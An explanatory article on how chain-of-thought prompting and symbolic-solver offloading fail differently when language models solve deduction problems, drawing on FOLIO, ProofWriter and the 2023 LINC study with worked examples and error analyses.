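# How chain-of-thought prompting and symbolic solvers fail differently in language-model logical reasoning

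## Two ways for a language model to solve a deduction problem

A deduction problem gives some statements to take as true and asks whether a further statement follows from them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can solve such problems in two ways. In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, also called free-text reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, step by step, until it reaches an answer. In symbolic offloading, the model only translates the statements into formulas of formal logic, and a separate program, called a solver, works out what follows from them. The term "formalization" refers to both the translation and the resulting formulas.

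The two methods can score about the same on a test but get different problems wrong, as Olausson, Gu and colleagues found with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *LINC* (2023). The reasons lie in how each method works, and a very small problem can illustrate most of them.

### True, False or Uncertain

The premises are the statements to take as true, and the conclusion is the statement in question. The answer is True if the conclusion follows from the premises, which means that no situation could make all the premises true and the conclusion false. The answer is False if the negation of the conclusion follows, and Uncertain if neither follows. True and False are the definite answers.

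*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a collection of such problems, includes an example that covers all three labels. The premises list six types of wild turkey, state that Tom is a wild turkey, and rule out five of the types for Tom. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True because that is the only type left. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False because a premise denies it. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Uncertain (FOLIO calls this label Unknown) because no premise mentions Joey. The labels concern only what follows from the premises, so if a premise stated that all turkeys are reptiles, "Tom is a reptile" would be True.

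Joey's case depends on the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the premises neither prove nor refute is unknown. The closed-world assumption treats any statement without a proof as false, just as a traveller assumes that a train missing from the timetable does not run. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides its test problems in both versions. The closed-world version has only two labels, true and false. The open-world version adds the label "unknown", and comparisons of CoT with offloading generally use this version.

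### Reading a formula

Offloading needs a formal language, typically first-order logic. A constant, such as Mira, names one particular thing. A predicate expresses a property or a relation and takes a fixed number of arguments, so Librarian(Mira) means "Mira is a librarian" and Taller(Mira, Tom) could mean "Mira is taller than Tom". A variable, such as x, can stand for anything, and "all x." in front of a formula means that the formula holds whatever x is. The sign & means "and", a minus sign means "not", and an arrow means "if … then". Textbooks write these four signs as ∀, ∧, ¬ and →. The language also has signs for "or" and "there is at least one".

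The arrow has a narrower meaning than the English "if". The formula "A -> B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. When A is false, B can be true or false, and A does not follow from B.

The names of the predicates don't affect the logic either. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the translation problem, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, that a formula stays logically the same if every predicate in it gets a meaningless name such as P1. A human reader associates the word Librarian with libraries, but a solver can only match it to other occurrences of the same string.

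### One problem, solved twice

The premises are that every librarian who owns a cat owns a lamp, that Mira is a librarian, and that Mira owns a cat. The conclusion is that Mira owns a lamp.

A CoT answer might read:

> We want to know whether Mira owns a lamp. Mira is a librarian, and she owns a cat. Every librarian who owns a cat owns a lamp. So Mira owns a lamp, and the statement is true.

With offloading, the model writes formulas instead. In the notation that Olausson and colleagues use, the three premises come first and the conclusion last:

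```
all x. (Librarian(x) & OwnsCat(x) -> OwnsLamp(x))
Librarian(Mira)
OwnsCat(Mira)

OwnsLamp(Mira)
```

The model's part in the deduction ends there. The solver now has two questions to settle, and the label depends on both results.

The first query is whether the premises prove OwnsLamp(Mira). A common method is proof by contradiction, in which the solver adds the opposite, -OwnsLamp(Mira), to the premises and tries to derive a contradiction. It first rewrites the rule as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true: for any x, either x is not a librarian, or x does not own a cat, or x owns a lamp. When x is Mira, the fact Librarian(Mira) rules out the first alternative, OwnsCat(Mira) rules out the second, and the added -OwnsLamp(Mira) rules out the third. This contradicts the rule, so the premises prove OwnsLamp(Mira).

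The second query checks whether the premises prove the negation, -OwnsLamp(Mira). The solver adds OwnsLamp(Mira) to the premises and again looks for a contradiction. After a few steps it can derive nothing new and has found no contradiction. The label is True because the premises prove the conclusion but not its negation.

Small changes to the problem give the other labels. If the conclusion were "Mira does not own a lamp", the first query would fail and the second would succeed, so the label would be False. Without the premise about Mira's cat, both queries would fail and the label would be Uncertain, or False under the closed-world assumption. If both queries succeed, the premises contradict each other.

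### Where the two methods came from

CoT prompting dates from 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples with written-out steps before a question. The model then wrote its own steps before answering. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school mathematics problems, while models well below about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gained nothing. To check whether the steps themselves were responsible, the team had the model write a row of dots in their place, or give its reasoning only after the answer. In both cases it did about as well as with no reasoning. Later in 2022, other researchers found that the instruction "let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without any examples.

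Three systems that use logic solvers followed in 2023, within months of each other: LINC, Logic-LM and SatLM. In all three, the model writes formulas and existing software does the deduction. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three stages, which fit the other systems reasonably well. The model formulates the problem in symbols, a solver reasons over the symbols, and a last component turns the solver's output into an answer. The main difference from LINC is that Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model for another try.

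Three pieces of software come up again and again in this research.

- Prover9 is an automatic theorem prover for first-order logic. It searches for proofs by the elimination of alternatives that the Mira example went through, a technique called resolution. LINC uses it for everything, and Logic-LM uses it for the FOLIO problems.
- Z3, from Microsoft, works on a slightly different question: whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. It also handles numbers, lists and other data. To test whether a conclusion follows, one gives Z3 the premises together with the negated conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows.
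- Lean is a proof assistant, used above all in mathematics. A person or a model writes both the statement and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean checks every step. It can fill in some steps automatically, but finding the proof is largely the writer's job, whereas Prover9 and Z3 need only the formulas.

CoT has changed more than offloading has since 2022, when researchers had to prompt for the steps. Developers now train models on problems with step-by-step solutions, and reasoning models write long chains without being asked. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models…*, describe this as the dominant approach in industry and offloading as more common in academic work. Results from 2022 and 2023 therefore concern a weaker form of CoT than today's.

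### Where an error can enter

In a chain of thought, the model reads the premises, chooses which to combine next, makes the inference, and repeats these steps until it states an answer. Each step can go wrong separately.

- Reading. The model might take the first premise to be "every librarian owns a lamp" and lose the cat. In Mira's case the answer would still come out right, by luck.
- Choosing a step. Three premises leave little to choose from. With twenty, the model can follow premises that lead nowhere, stop too early, and report that there is not enough information.
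- Making the step. Suppose the premises stated that Mira owns a lamp and left out the cat, and the conclusion were that she owns a cat. The right label is Uncertain. A model that runs the rule backwards answers True.
- Stating the answer. The chain may correctly find that nothing settles the matter and then end with "False".

The first kind of luck does occur. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led to right answers on the school mathematics problems, and two had reached them by coincidence. In a revised version of their paper, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong answers on FOLIO. In about 65% of them, the model had failed to put together the chain of steps that the problem needed. In another 25%, a particular step was faulty. Conclusions with complicated grammar accounted for about 5%, and shortcuts from common sense for the last 5%. So on FOLIO, GPT-4 failed much more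 often because it couldn't find the right chain of steps than because it got a particular step wrong.

Offloading removes two of these difficulties for the model, because the solver chooses the steps and carries them out. Errors can still occur elsewhere.

- Syntax. A missing parenthesis is enough to stop the solver. So is a predicate that has one argument in one formula and two in another. The solver then returns an error message and no label.
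- Meaning. The formulas run, but they do not match the sentences. If the model writes OwnsCat in the rule and HasCat(Mira) for the fact, the solver has two unrelated predicates, both queries fail, and the label is Uncertain.
- Missing background facts. If the third premise were "Mira owns a Siamese", nearly every reader would fill in that a Siamese is a cat. The solver cannot, unless a formula states it.
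- Search. Some problems take a solver longer than anyone will wait. For first-order logic in general this is unavoidable: no procedure can recognise every case in which a conclusion does not follow, so a search for a proof that does not exist may never end. A solver that stops at a time limit has found no proof, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

A formalization is faithful if its formulas mean exactly what the original sentences mean. Passing the syntax check is much easier. Schoelkopf and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translate FOLIO problems, and around 93% of the translations were syntactically valid. But when they ran GPT-4's formulas through a solver, only about 64% of the resulting labels were correct, even though its prompt included eight worked translations.

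Faithfulness is also hard to check because a sentence can have more than one faithful formalization. Brunello and colleagues give three defensible formalizations of "Every student passed some exam." One treats exams as objects that students pass. Another uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam(x), and so can't express which exam a student passed. The Mira formulas similarly use OwnsCat(x), which is enough for this problem but couldn't support a further question about the cat itself. Whether a formalization is good enough depends on the other sentences it will be combined with.

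Logic-LM's last stage, which turns the solver's output into an answer, causes the least trouble on this task. Fixed rules can do the conversion without the model, for example by mapping a proof of the conclusion to True. The solver's output needs more interpretation for puzzles that ask for an arrangement of objects.

### FOLIO and ProofWriter

Most of the evidence on these two methods comes from two test sets, which are hard in different ways.

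Computer science students and researchers with training in logic spent 980 hours writing FOLIO, which has 487 sets of premises with about 1,430 conclusions. They wrote 304 of the sets from scratch, taking ideas from random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, they added real-life content to abstract templates that chain together classical two-premise arguments ("all M are P, all S are M"). The problems need up to seven steps of reasoning, most often four. The validation problems that Olausson and colleagues used have 5.3 premises on average.

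Every FOLIO sentence comes with a formula, and a solver checks that the formulas yield the stated label. FOLIO also includes common-sense premises, added by hand where the proof needed them, such as that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. The problems are hard for people too. Students who knew first-order logic got 96% right, and high school and community college students got 62%.

The checking missed some errors. Olausson and colleagues removed 22 of 204 validation problems for defects such as unbalanced parentheses or labels that the formulas did not support. Brunello and colleagues report that several later analyses found more errors, enough to distort models' scores substantially, and have released a corrected version of FOLIO. Small differences in scores on the original are therefore not very reliable.

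A program generates the problems in ProofWriter by creating facts and rules in a simple logical language and turning them into English with templates, which produces sentences such as "If someone is blue then they are kind." In one problem, the question is whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue, so Charlie is kind. Kind people are young, so Charlie is young. Charlie is also big, and anyone big and young is quiet, so Charlie is quiet. The proof has three steps, and the problem includes other facts and rules that the proof does not use.

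Because the program starts from the logic, it can also work out every possible proof. Researchers therefore know each problem's exact depth, meaning the number of steps in its shortest proof, and can plot accuracy against it. The sample in the LINC study has 360 problems, spread evenly over the three labels and over depths from 0 to 5. It averages 18.8 premises per problem, more than three times FOLIO's average.

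ProofWriter therefore mainly tests long deductions among irrelevant premises. Its sentences are easy to translate, and Brunello and colleagues caution that sentences from templates poorly reflect how hard it is to formalize free-form English. FOLIO has fewer premises per problem and far more varied language, so it mainly tests translation. A method's score on one benchmark predicts little about its score on the other. ProofWriter is also dated. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that strong models from 2025 came close to the maximum score on its depth-5 problems with CoT alone, and that adding a solver typically improved their scores by less than one percentage point.

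### Voting over repeated samples

Many published scores come from several attempts at each problem. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different chains of thought or different formulas. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made use of this. They sampled many chains for one question, ignored the reasoning, and took the most frequent final answer. If the samples give answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

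$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the sum simply counts the votes for answer $a$. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM model went from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school mathematics problems. The authors' explanation is that different correct chains end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to scatter.

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right about 65% of the time with three samples and about 73% with nine, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that voting can work even when only 30% of the samples are right, provided the wrong answers are diverse.

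That second condition cannot hold with three labels. If 30% of the samples give the right label, the other 70% are split between two wrong ones, so at least one of those gets 35% or more and wins the vote. Voting also doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently. If it misreads the same premise in seven samples out of ten, taking more samples only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

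This may partly explain why voting has helped CoT so little on FOLIO. Schoelkopf and colleagues measured a rise from 68.9% to 69.5% for GPT-4. Olausson and colleagues, who took ten samples per problem, found that voting did not help CoT but did help offloading, especially with weaker models. In offloading, the model writes a new formalization for each vote, and the solver determines the label. Weaker models often write formulas that do not run, and ten attempts make it more likely that some will. A comparison that allows voting therefore tends to favour offloading. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke allow each method only one attempt and pick an answer at random when the formulas fail to run.

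## What logic predicts about the errors of each method

When a translation only loses information, the solver may answer Uncertain where the right label is True or False, but it cannot give a wrong definite answer. This is because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never stops a conclusion from following.

Extra premises can only exclude situations. If no situation made the original premises true and the conclusion false, adding premises cannot create one. In symbols, where $\Gamma \vdash \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is provable from the premises $\Gamma$,

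$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi \text{ and } \Gamma \subseteq \Gamma', \text{ then } \Gamma' \vdash \varphi.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* proves that adding premises never stops a conclusion from following, by checking that each rule of deduction still works with extra premises present. Removing premises therefore never makes a new conclusion follow.

Suppose a model drops one premise and translates everything else correctly. The solver can prove only what it could have proved from the full set of premises. If the correct label is True, the solver outputs True if it can still prove the conclusion and Uncertain if it can't. Likewise, if the correct label is False, it outputs False or Uncertain. If the correct label is Uncertain, the output is still Uncertain.

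The same holds when a premise is translated into a weaker formula. One formula is weaker than another if it follows from the other but does not imply it, as "somebody owns a cat" is weaker than "Mira owns a cat". If a faithful translation implies every formula the solver is given, it also implies everything the solver proves from those formulas.

Formulas that are stronger than the original premises can cause errors on different problems. If they don't contradict each other, they still imply everything the faithful formulas imply, so a True problem stays True. But they may also settle a question that the original premises leave open, which gives an Uncertain problem a definite answer. A translation of the premises can turn True into False only if it loses some information and adds other information, or if its formulas contradict each other.

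All this assumes a correct translation of the conclusion, which has to meet a stricter standard than premises do. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) defines a formula as necessary for a sentence if the sentence entails the formula, and sufficient if the formula entails the sentence. Premises are assumptions, so their formulas only have to be necessary. For the conclusion, a sufficient formula makes a True answer safe, because proving the formula proves the sentence, and a necessary formula makes a False answer safe, because refuting the formula refutes the sentence. A system that can return either label needs both properties, so the conclusion's formula must be equivalent to the sentence.

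Voting among candidate formulas does not ensure that the implication runs in the right direction. Acar and Goldweber had experts judge 20 cloud-security requirements. A formula for these has to be sufficient because a computer system will enforce it. The formula with the most equivalent versions among the candidates was unsafe in 25% of cases.

### Mistranslating the Mira problem

The table shows several mistranslations of the rule that every librarian who owns a cat owns a lamp. The conclusion is always that Mira owns a lamp, but the facts about her vary.

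| Error in the formulas | Facts in the problem | Right label | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact `OwnsCat(Mira)` is missing | Librarian, owns a cat | True | Uncertain |
| The rule has lost a condition: `Librarian(x) -> OwnsLamp(x)` | Librarian | Uncertain | True |
| The rule runs backwards: `OwnsLamp(x) -> Librarian(x) & OwnsCat(x)` | Librarian, owns a cat | True | Uncertain |
| The rule runs backwards, as above | Librarian, owns no cat | Uncertain | False |
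| An extra rule: `Librarian(x) -> OwnsCat(x)` | Librarian | Uncertain | True |
| An extra fact: `-OwnsCat(Mira)` | Librarian, owns a cat | True | Both queries succeed |

When the model leaves out a fact, it weakens the premises, as monotonicity predicts, but leaving out a condition of a rule strengthens them. A condition in front of the arrow limits the rule to fewer people, so without it the rule applies to more. The effect of an omission therefore depends on where the missing words were. Shortening "Mira owns a cat and a dog" to "Mira owns a cat" weakens the premise, while shortening "Mira owns a cat or a dog" to "Mira owns a cat" strengthens it.

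*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) classifies both missing premises and dropped conditions as omissions in translation. That is a sensible description of what the model did, but the two errors have opposite effects on the label. The word "lossy" also covers both errors. Olausson and colleagues use it to explain why offloading in their study gave relatively few definite answers, most of them right. Their explanation works for lost facts but would fail if the model often lost conditions.

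The reversed rule is neither weaker nor stronger than the original, so it can produce errors of both kinds. It blocks the proof that Mira owns a lamp and allows an invalid inference from "Mira owns no cat" to "Mira owns no lamp".

Extra rules sometimes help. With Mira's Siamese, adding the rule that Siamese are cats repairs the translation. The rule that all librarians own cats has the same form but no basis in the text, and the solver cannot distinguish between them. It would also accept the conclusion itself as a premise, and models occasionally supply it as one.

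### Contradictory formulas

The last row of the table is the worst case because contradictory premises entail every statement, a result logicians call explosion. Suppose the premises include both `OwnsCat(Mira)` and `-OwnsCat(Mira)`, and the conclusion to test is that Mira owns a submarine. A solver that works by contradiction assumes that she owns no submarine and looks for a contradiction. It finds one between the two statements about the cat. This contradiction doesn't involve the assumption, but the method treats any contradiction as refuting the assumption, so the solver reports that Mira owns a submarine. It can prove in the same way that she doesn't own one.

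Some logicians reject this pattern of inference, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* covers the systems they have built without it. Prover9 and Z3 use classical logic, so explosion is a practical problem for them.

When formulas contradict each other, both a conclusion and its negation can be proved from them, so the label depends on which one the solver tries first. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) use Prover9 to recheck problems that a language model has answered with Uncertain. Their system tries to prove the conclusion first, then its negation, and the first success decides the label. Prover9 changed 378 answers, 52 of them to a wrong label, and 41 of those 52 came from contradictory formulas. The share of False problems labeled True rose from 2.7% to 6.0%, which reflects the order of the queries.

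One cause that Canoğlu and Qara mention is an exclusive "either … or" that the model translated as inclusive. In a plain statement, this error only weakens the premise, so it cannot create a contradiction. In the condition of a rule, however, it makes the rule stronger. For example, the premises might say that "anyone who owns either a cat or a dog, but not both, owns a lamp", and that Mira owns both and has no lamp. Under the inclusive reading, the rule implies that Mira owns a lamp, which contradicts the premise that she has none.

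Running both queries to the end exposes the contradiction, because both succeed. A system that stops after its first success misses it. Sometimes the contradiction is in the original text. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems whose premises contradict each other, so even a perfect translation of them lets a solver prove any conclusion.

Canoğlu and Qara also tested ordinary offloading, in which the whole problem is translated, on five recent models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. On ProofWriter, every definite answer was right. The models missed about 4% of the True problems and 4% of the False ones, always by answering Uncertain, as would happen if translation only lost information. On FOLIO, 98.8% of the False answers were right but only 90.7% of the True answers. The gap was wider on ProverQA, whose problems take six to nine reasoning steps, at 98.5% against 82.0%. Contradictions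 may explain part of this, if the prover tried the True side first here as well. Either way, translations of harder text also add or distort information.

### Why prose reasoning has no such guarantee

The guarantee for offloading depends on the solver using only the formulas it is given. A model that reasons in prose can also draw on whatever it learned in training, much as people use background knowledge in most ordinary reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the standard example: people who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, then withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Here an added premise removes a conclusion, which cannot happen in deduction because deduction is monotonic.

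Overlooking a premise can lead a chain of thought to a wrong definite answer where a solver would answer Uncertain. Suppose the premises are that Tweety is a bird, that Tweety is a penguin, and that no penguin flies, and the conclusion is that Tweety flies. The right label is False. If the translation into logic omits the second premise, the solver answers Uncertain. If a chain of thought overlooks the same premise, the model may assume that birds fly and answer True.

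Invalid steps can enter in a similar way. Someone who sees wet streets may reasonably infer that it has rained, since rain would explain them. As a deduction, this is invalid because it applies the rule "if it rains, the streets get wet" backwards, like concluding that Mira owns a cat because she owns a lamp. In a chain of thought, the model can state the rule correctly and still apply it backwards two sentences later, whereas in offloading a reversed rule has to appear in a formula, where anyone can look for it.

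Background knowledge also helps, as in the Siamese cat example, where CoT gets the right answer without an explicit rule. A chain that stops too early errs on the side of caution. Logic allows all these outcomes for CoT, but it rules out some of them for offloading to a solver, provided the translation adds no information.

### A simple model of how errors add up

The amount of work also differs. In offloading, the model has to translate every sentence, including those that turn out to be irrelevant. In CoT, it has to get every step of the deduction right. If it translates each of $n$ sentences correctly with probability $p$, and makes each of $d$ steps correctly with probability $q$, and if all errors are independent, then

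$$P(\text{offloading succeeds}) \approx p^n, \qquad P(\text{CoT succeeds}) \approx q^d.$$

The values of $p$ and $q$ here are invented for illustration. For a deep ProofWriter problem, $n$ is about 19 and $d$ is 5. With $p = 0.995$ and $q = 0.9$, offloading succeeds with probability 0.91 and CoT with probability 0.59. A FOLIO problem has five premises and takes four steps. If $q$ stays the same and $p$ drops to 0.92 because the sentences are harder, both methods succeed with probability 0.66. So the two methods can tie on one test set and differ widely on another, even if the model is equally good at single deductive steps in both.

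The model also shows how accurate the translation has to be. In the ProofWriter case, offloading is ahead only when $p$ exceeds $q^{d/n}$, which is about 0.973. At $p = 0.97$, its success rate falls to 0.56.

The formula $p^n$ treats all translation errors as equally serious, and they are not. A syntax error in any sentence can stop the whole run. A lost premise matters only if the proof needs it. Canoğlu and Qara describe a missing premise, along with an undeclared predicate, as something that makes the whole program fail, but by monotonicity a missing premise spoils only the proofs that use it. A better estimate for a True or False problem is therefore

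$$P(\text{offloading succeeds}) \approx s^n f^k,$$

where $s$ is the probability that a formula runs, $f$ is the probability that a formula that runs has kept its content, and $k$ is the number of premises in the proof. Take $s = 0.998$ and $f = 0.997$, which multiply to the same 0.995 as before. A five-step chain that starts from one fact and uses one rule per step needs six premises. The estimate rises from 0.91 to about 0.95. For an Uncertain problem there is no proof to lose, so only $s^n$ remains, or 0.96.

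This correction doesn't cover errors that strengthen a premise. Those can affect the result wherever they occur in the problem, because even a false rule about an irrelevant topic may allow a new derivation of the conclusion or contradict another premise. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Using OwnsCat in one formula and HasCat in another is a mismatch between two sentences, and 19 sentences form 171 pairs in which a mismatch could occur.

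For CoT, $q^d$ is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because a model may notice a bad step and correct it later in the chain, as reasoning models regularly do. It is probably too optimistic in another, because it uses the same $q$ for short and long problems. $q$ includes choosing a step as well as executing it, and the choice gets harder as the number of irrelevant premises grows.

### When the solver runs out of time

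Even with a perfect translation, the solver must still search for a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) explains that a run can end in three ways: the program finds a proof, detects that no proof exists, or runs out of resources. Many systems for this task use the same label, Uncertain, for the last two.

First-order logic is semi-decidable. If a conclusion follows from the premises, a complete method such as resolution will find a proof after finitely many steps. If it doesn't follow, the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. Olausson and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard, a term for problems with no known fast solution, but this understates the difficulty of full first-order logic.

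An endless search doesn't need an exotic problem. Suppose the premises are that Mira is a librarian and that every librarian has trained another librarian:

```
Librarian(Mira)
all x. (Librarian(x) -> exists y. (Librarian(y) & Trained(x, y)))
```

The question is again whether Mira owns a lamp. A naive search introduces the librarian whom Mira trained, then the one whom that librarian trained, and so on without end. A better strategy would avoid this endless search, since none of the premises concern lamps, but no strategy avoids every endless search. The original Mira problem and typical ProofWriter problems name a few individuals and have no rules that introduce new ones, so the solver eventually runs out of facts to derive.

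*Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Temporal Order based on Japanese CCG* (2022) applies a prover called Vampire to Japanese sentences about time, and shows how a timeout can look like a real answer. The system answers "unknown" if it proves neither the hypothesis nor its negation within 300 seconds. Some problems were too complex for Vampire to prove quickly, and the system labels these "unknown" whatever the right answer is. Negating the hypothesis made its formula even more complex, so the researchers swapped the words for "before" and "after" rather than negate it. Without this workaround, timeouts would affect False problems more than True ones.

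A timeout, like a lost premise, makes the solver prove less than it could have, so the error is towards Uncertain. An Uncertain answer can be checked by finding two situations in which all the premises are true, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. If the premises say only that Mira is a librarian, for example, she might or might not own a lamp, and describing both cases proves that the label is right. Mace4, the companion program to Prover9, searches for such situations, but only finite ones, and some sets of premises are true only in infinite ones.

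### How often each error occurs

This reasoning doesn't predict how often any error occurs. Whether a model drops facts more often than conditions, or ends a chain of thought in an unsupported True more often than an unnecessary Uncertain, depends on the particular model and text.

Canoğlu and Qara's results show that an error logic allows may not be a common one. Before any prover was used, their five models wrote out proofs in ordinary sentences, in a fixed format that listed the premises behind each step, and then chose a label. Logic allows such reasoning to err towards definite answers, but the models mostly erred towards Uncertain. Where the right label was True or False, they answered Uncertain in 19% to 47% of cases, depending on the test set, and gave the opposite label in at most 3.1%. They tended to reason correctly but stop too soon, and Prover9 could confirm 93% of their steps.

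Even the comparison with offloading differed between test sets. On FOLIO, offloading identified fewer of the True and False problems (71% and 62%) than the models' own proofs did (81% and 72%), but its definite answers were somewhat more reliable. On ProverQA, offloading identified more of both (67% and 55%, against 55% and 47%), but its True answers were right less often (82% of the time, against 89%).

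## Both methods on the same problems: the 2023 LINC study

Average scores can't show whether two methods fail on the same problems. That requires running both methods with the same model on the same problems and comparing the results one by one, as Olausson and colleagues did with GPT-4 on FOLIO. CoT scored 75.3% and LINC, their system for offloading reasoning to a symbolic solver, scored 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 182.

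### The set-up

The comparison used the 182 FOLIO validation problems left after the team removed 22 faulty ones. Of those 22, ten had unequal numbers of premises and formulas, eight had labels that did not follow from their formulas, and four had unbalanced parentheses.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 received eight worked examples before each problem. Both methods used the same eight problems from FOLIO's training set. The LINC examples showed a formula under each sentence, and the CoT examples showed a paragraph of reasoning. The team wrote the reasoning and the formulas for the conclusions by hand because the training set had neither. They tried only this selection and did not tune it for either method.

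Each method's answer was the majority vote of ten attempts, and if two labels tied, the one that had come up first won.

### How the translations failed

Some translations left out a fact that every reader would supply. One FOLIO problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book "Walden". GPT-4 wrote:

```
all x. all y. (Person(x) & Reads(x, y) & Book(y) -> Gains(x, Knowledge))
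Reads(Harry, Walden)
```

The rule applies only to persons and books. GPT-4 wrote no formula stating that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not prove that Harry gained anything, and the answer was Uncertain instead of True. Olausson and colleagues present this as a case of unstated information, but they note that this is only half of the problem. GPT-4 also left out that "Walden" is a book, even though that fact is in the text.

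In other cases the formulas included the fact, but in a form the solver couldn't use. A premise describes Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician, and the conclusion is that Schmidt was German. The paper's short version of the example has a single predicate, `NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt)`. A solver treats this as unrelated to `German(HeinrichSchmidt)`, so the answer is again Uncertain. The full formulas in the appendix separate "Nazi" from the rest, but "German" is still part of `GermanPolitician`.

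The appendix prints four such failures by GPT-4 in full, and in three of them a single repair would not have been enough. Harry's problem needs two added facts. In a problem about an animal called KiKi, the paper notes that the formulas never state that KiKi is an animal. But GPT-4 also used `NotLike` in one rule and `Like` in another as unrelated predicates, although the proof needs them to be opposites. A third problem asks whether some cove in Antarctica is named after a place in Bulgaria. The paper notes that the formulas never state that Barutin Cove is a cove, but they also put the cove `On` Snow Island, while the rule that chains locations together uses only `In`. In these three problems, a system that repaired one gap at a time would have produced the same label after the first repair.

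Syntax errors affected 13% of GPT-4's generations, against 24% for GPT-3.5 and 38% for StarCoder+, a much smaller open model. The most common error was using one symbol in two roles. For instance, `Summer(x)` might mean that a year has a summer, while `Loves(x, Summer)` treats summer as a thing that someone loves. Voting hid most of these errors, so only about 2% of LINC's final answers were error messages. Some problems evidently cause the same mistake repeatedly. On two problems, all ten of GPT-4's formalizations failed because of mismatched roles. If each attempt had failed independently with a probability of 13%, the chance of all ten failing on a given problem would have been about one in 700 million.

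*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) reran LINC with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and again found mismatched numbers of arguments and malformed formulas.

Outright mistranslation was rare. GPT-3.5 turned "Platypus have no teeth" into `-NoTeeth(Platypus)`, which gives platypuses teeth, but the study found very few such mistakes by GPT-4. Unlike a missing fact, a false formula can produce a wrong "True" or "False" label.

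### How the prose failed

Sometimes the final answer did not match the reasoning before it. One problem gives a few facts about mammals and teeth and asks whether platypuses are reptiles. GPT-4 correctly wrote that the premises contained no evidence for this, but then concluded that the statement was false. The right label is Uncertain, because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. GPT-4 made the same mistake with the conclusion "Space is a vampire". It may have relied on general knowledge, since both statements are false in the real world, or it may have treated "unproven" as "false", as the closed-world assumption does.

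Newer models can also give a wrong answer after correct reasoning. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested five models on logical operators with unfamiliar names. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers at a depth of seven steps, and in all 31 cases every written step was correct.

Other chains contained an invalid step. In one problem, international students have either an F1 or a J1 visa, and those with an F1 visa must apply for one of two work permits, CPT or OPT, if they want to work. Mike, an international student, must apply for CPT if he wants to work. GPT-4 concluded that Mike had an F1 visa. But the premises don't rule out that J1 students also need CPT, so the right label is Uncertain. GPT-4 reversed the rule, as in the Mira example, an error known as the fallacy of the converse.

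A second example in the paper appears under the same heading but contains a different mistake. Bonnie is either both a student and engaged with school events, or neither. The question is whether she often performs in talent shows. GPT-4 was right to consider both cases, but it rejected the second as contradictory because Bonnie could not then be a student. She isn't a student in that case, so there is no contradiction and the answer remains undetermined.

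The last group of chains never found the proof. The premises of one problem amount to the following:

- Nothing that can carry several passengers is empty.
- Every airline can carry several passengers.
- Every plane is empty.
- Every Boeing 707 is a plane.
- There are no Greyhound planes unless Greyhound is an airline.

The conclusion is that a Greyhound is a Boeing 707, and the correct label is False. If a Greyhound were a Boeing 707, it would be a plane and therefore empty, so it couldn't carry several passengers. It would then not be an airline, which means there would be no Greyhound planes, contradicting the supposition. GPT-4's chains instead looked for a premise linking Greyhounds to Boeing 707s, found none, and answered Uncertain. None of the ten chains started by supposing that a Greyhound is a Boeing 707, whereas a prover like Prover9 starts every query with this kind of supposition.

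Olausson and colleagues counted only the syntax errors, but each method's predicted labels give some idea of how often the other types of failure occurred.

### Definite and Uncertain answers

LINC answered Uncertain on 57% of the problems and CoT on 41%. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for CoT. But LINC had lower recall, correctly answering only 60% of the problems whose correct answer was True or False, compared with 75% for CoT.

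These percentages and the two accuracies are enough to estimate how many problems each represents, though rounding could put each count off by one or two.

| Answer | CoT | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| True or False, right | 87 | 70 |
| True or False, wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Uncertain, right | 50 | 62 |
| Uncertain, wrong | 25 | 42 |
| Error message | 0 | 3 |

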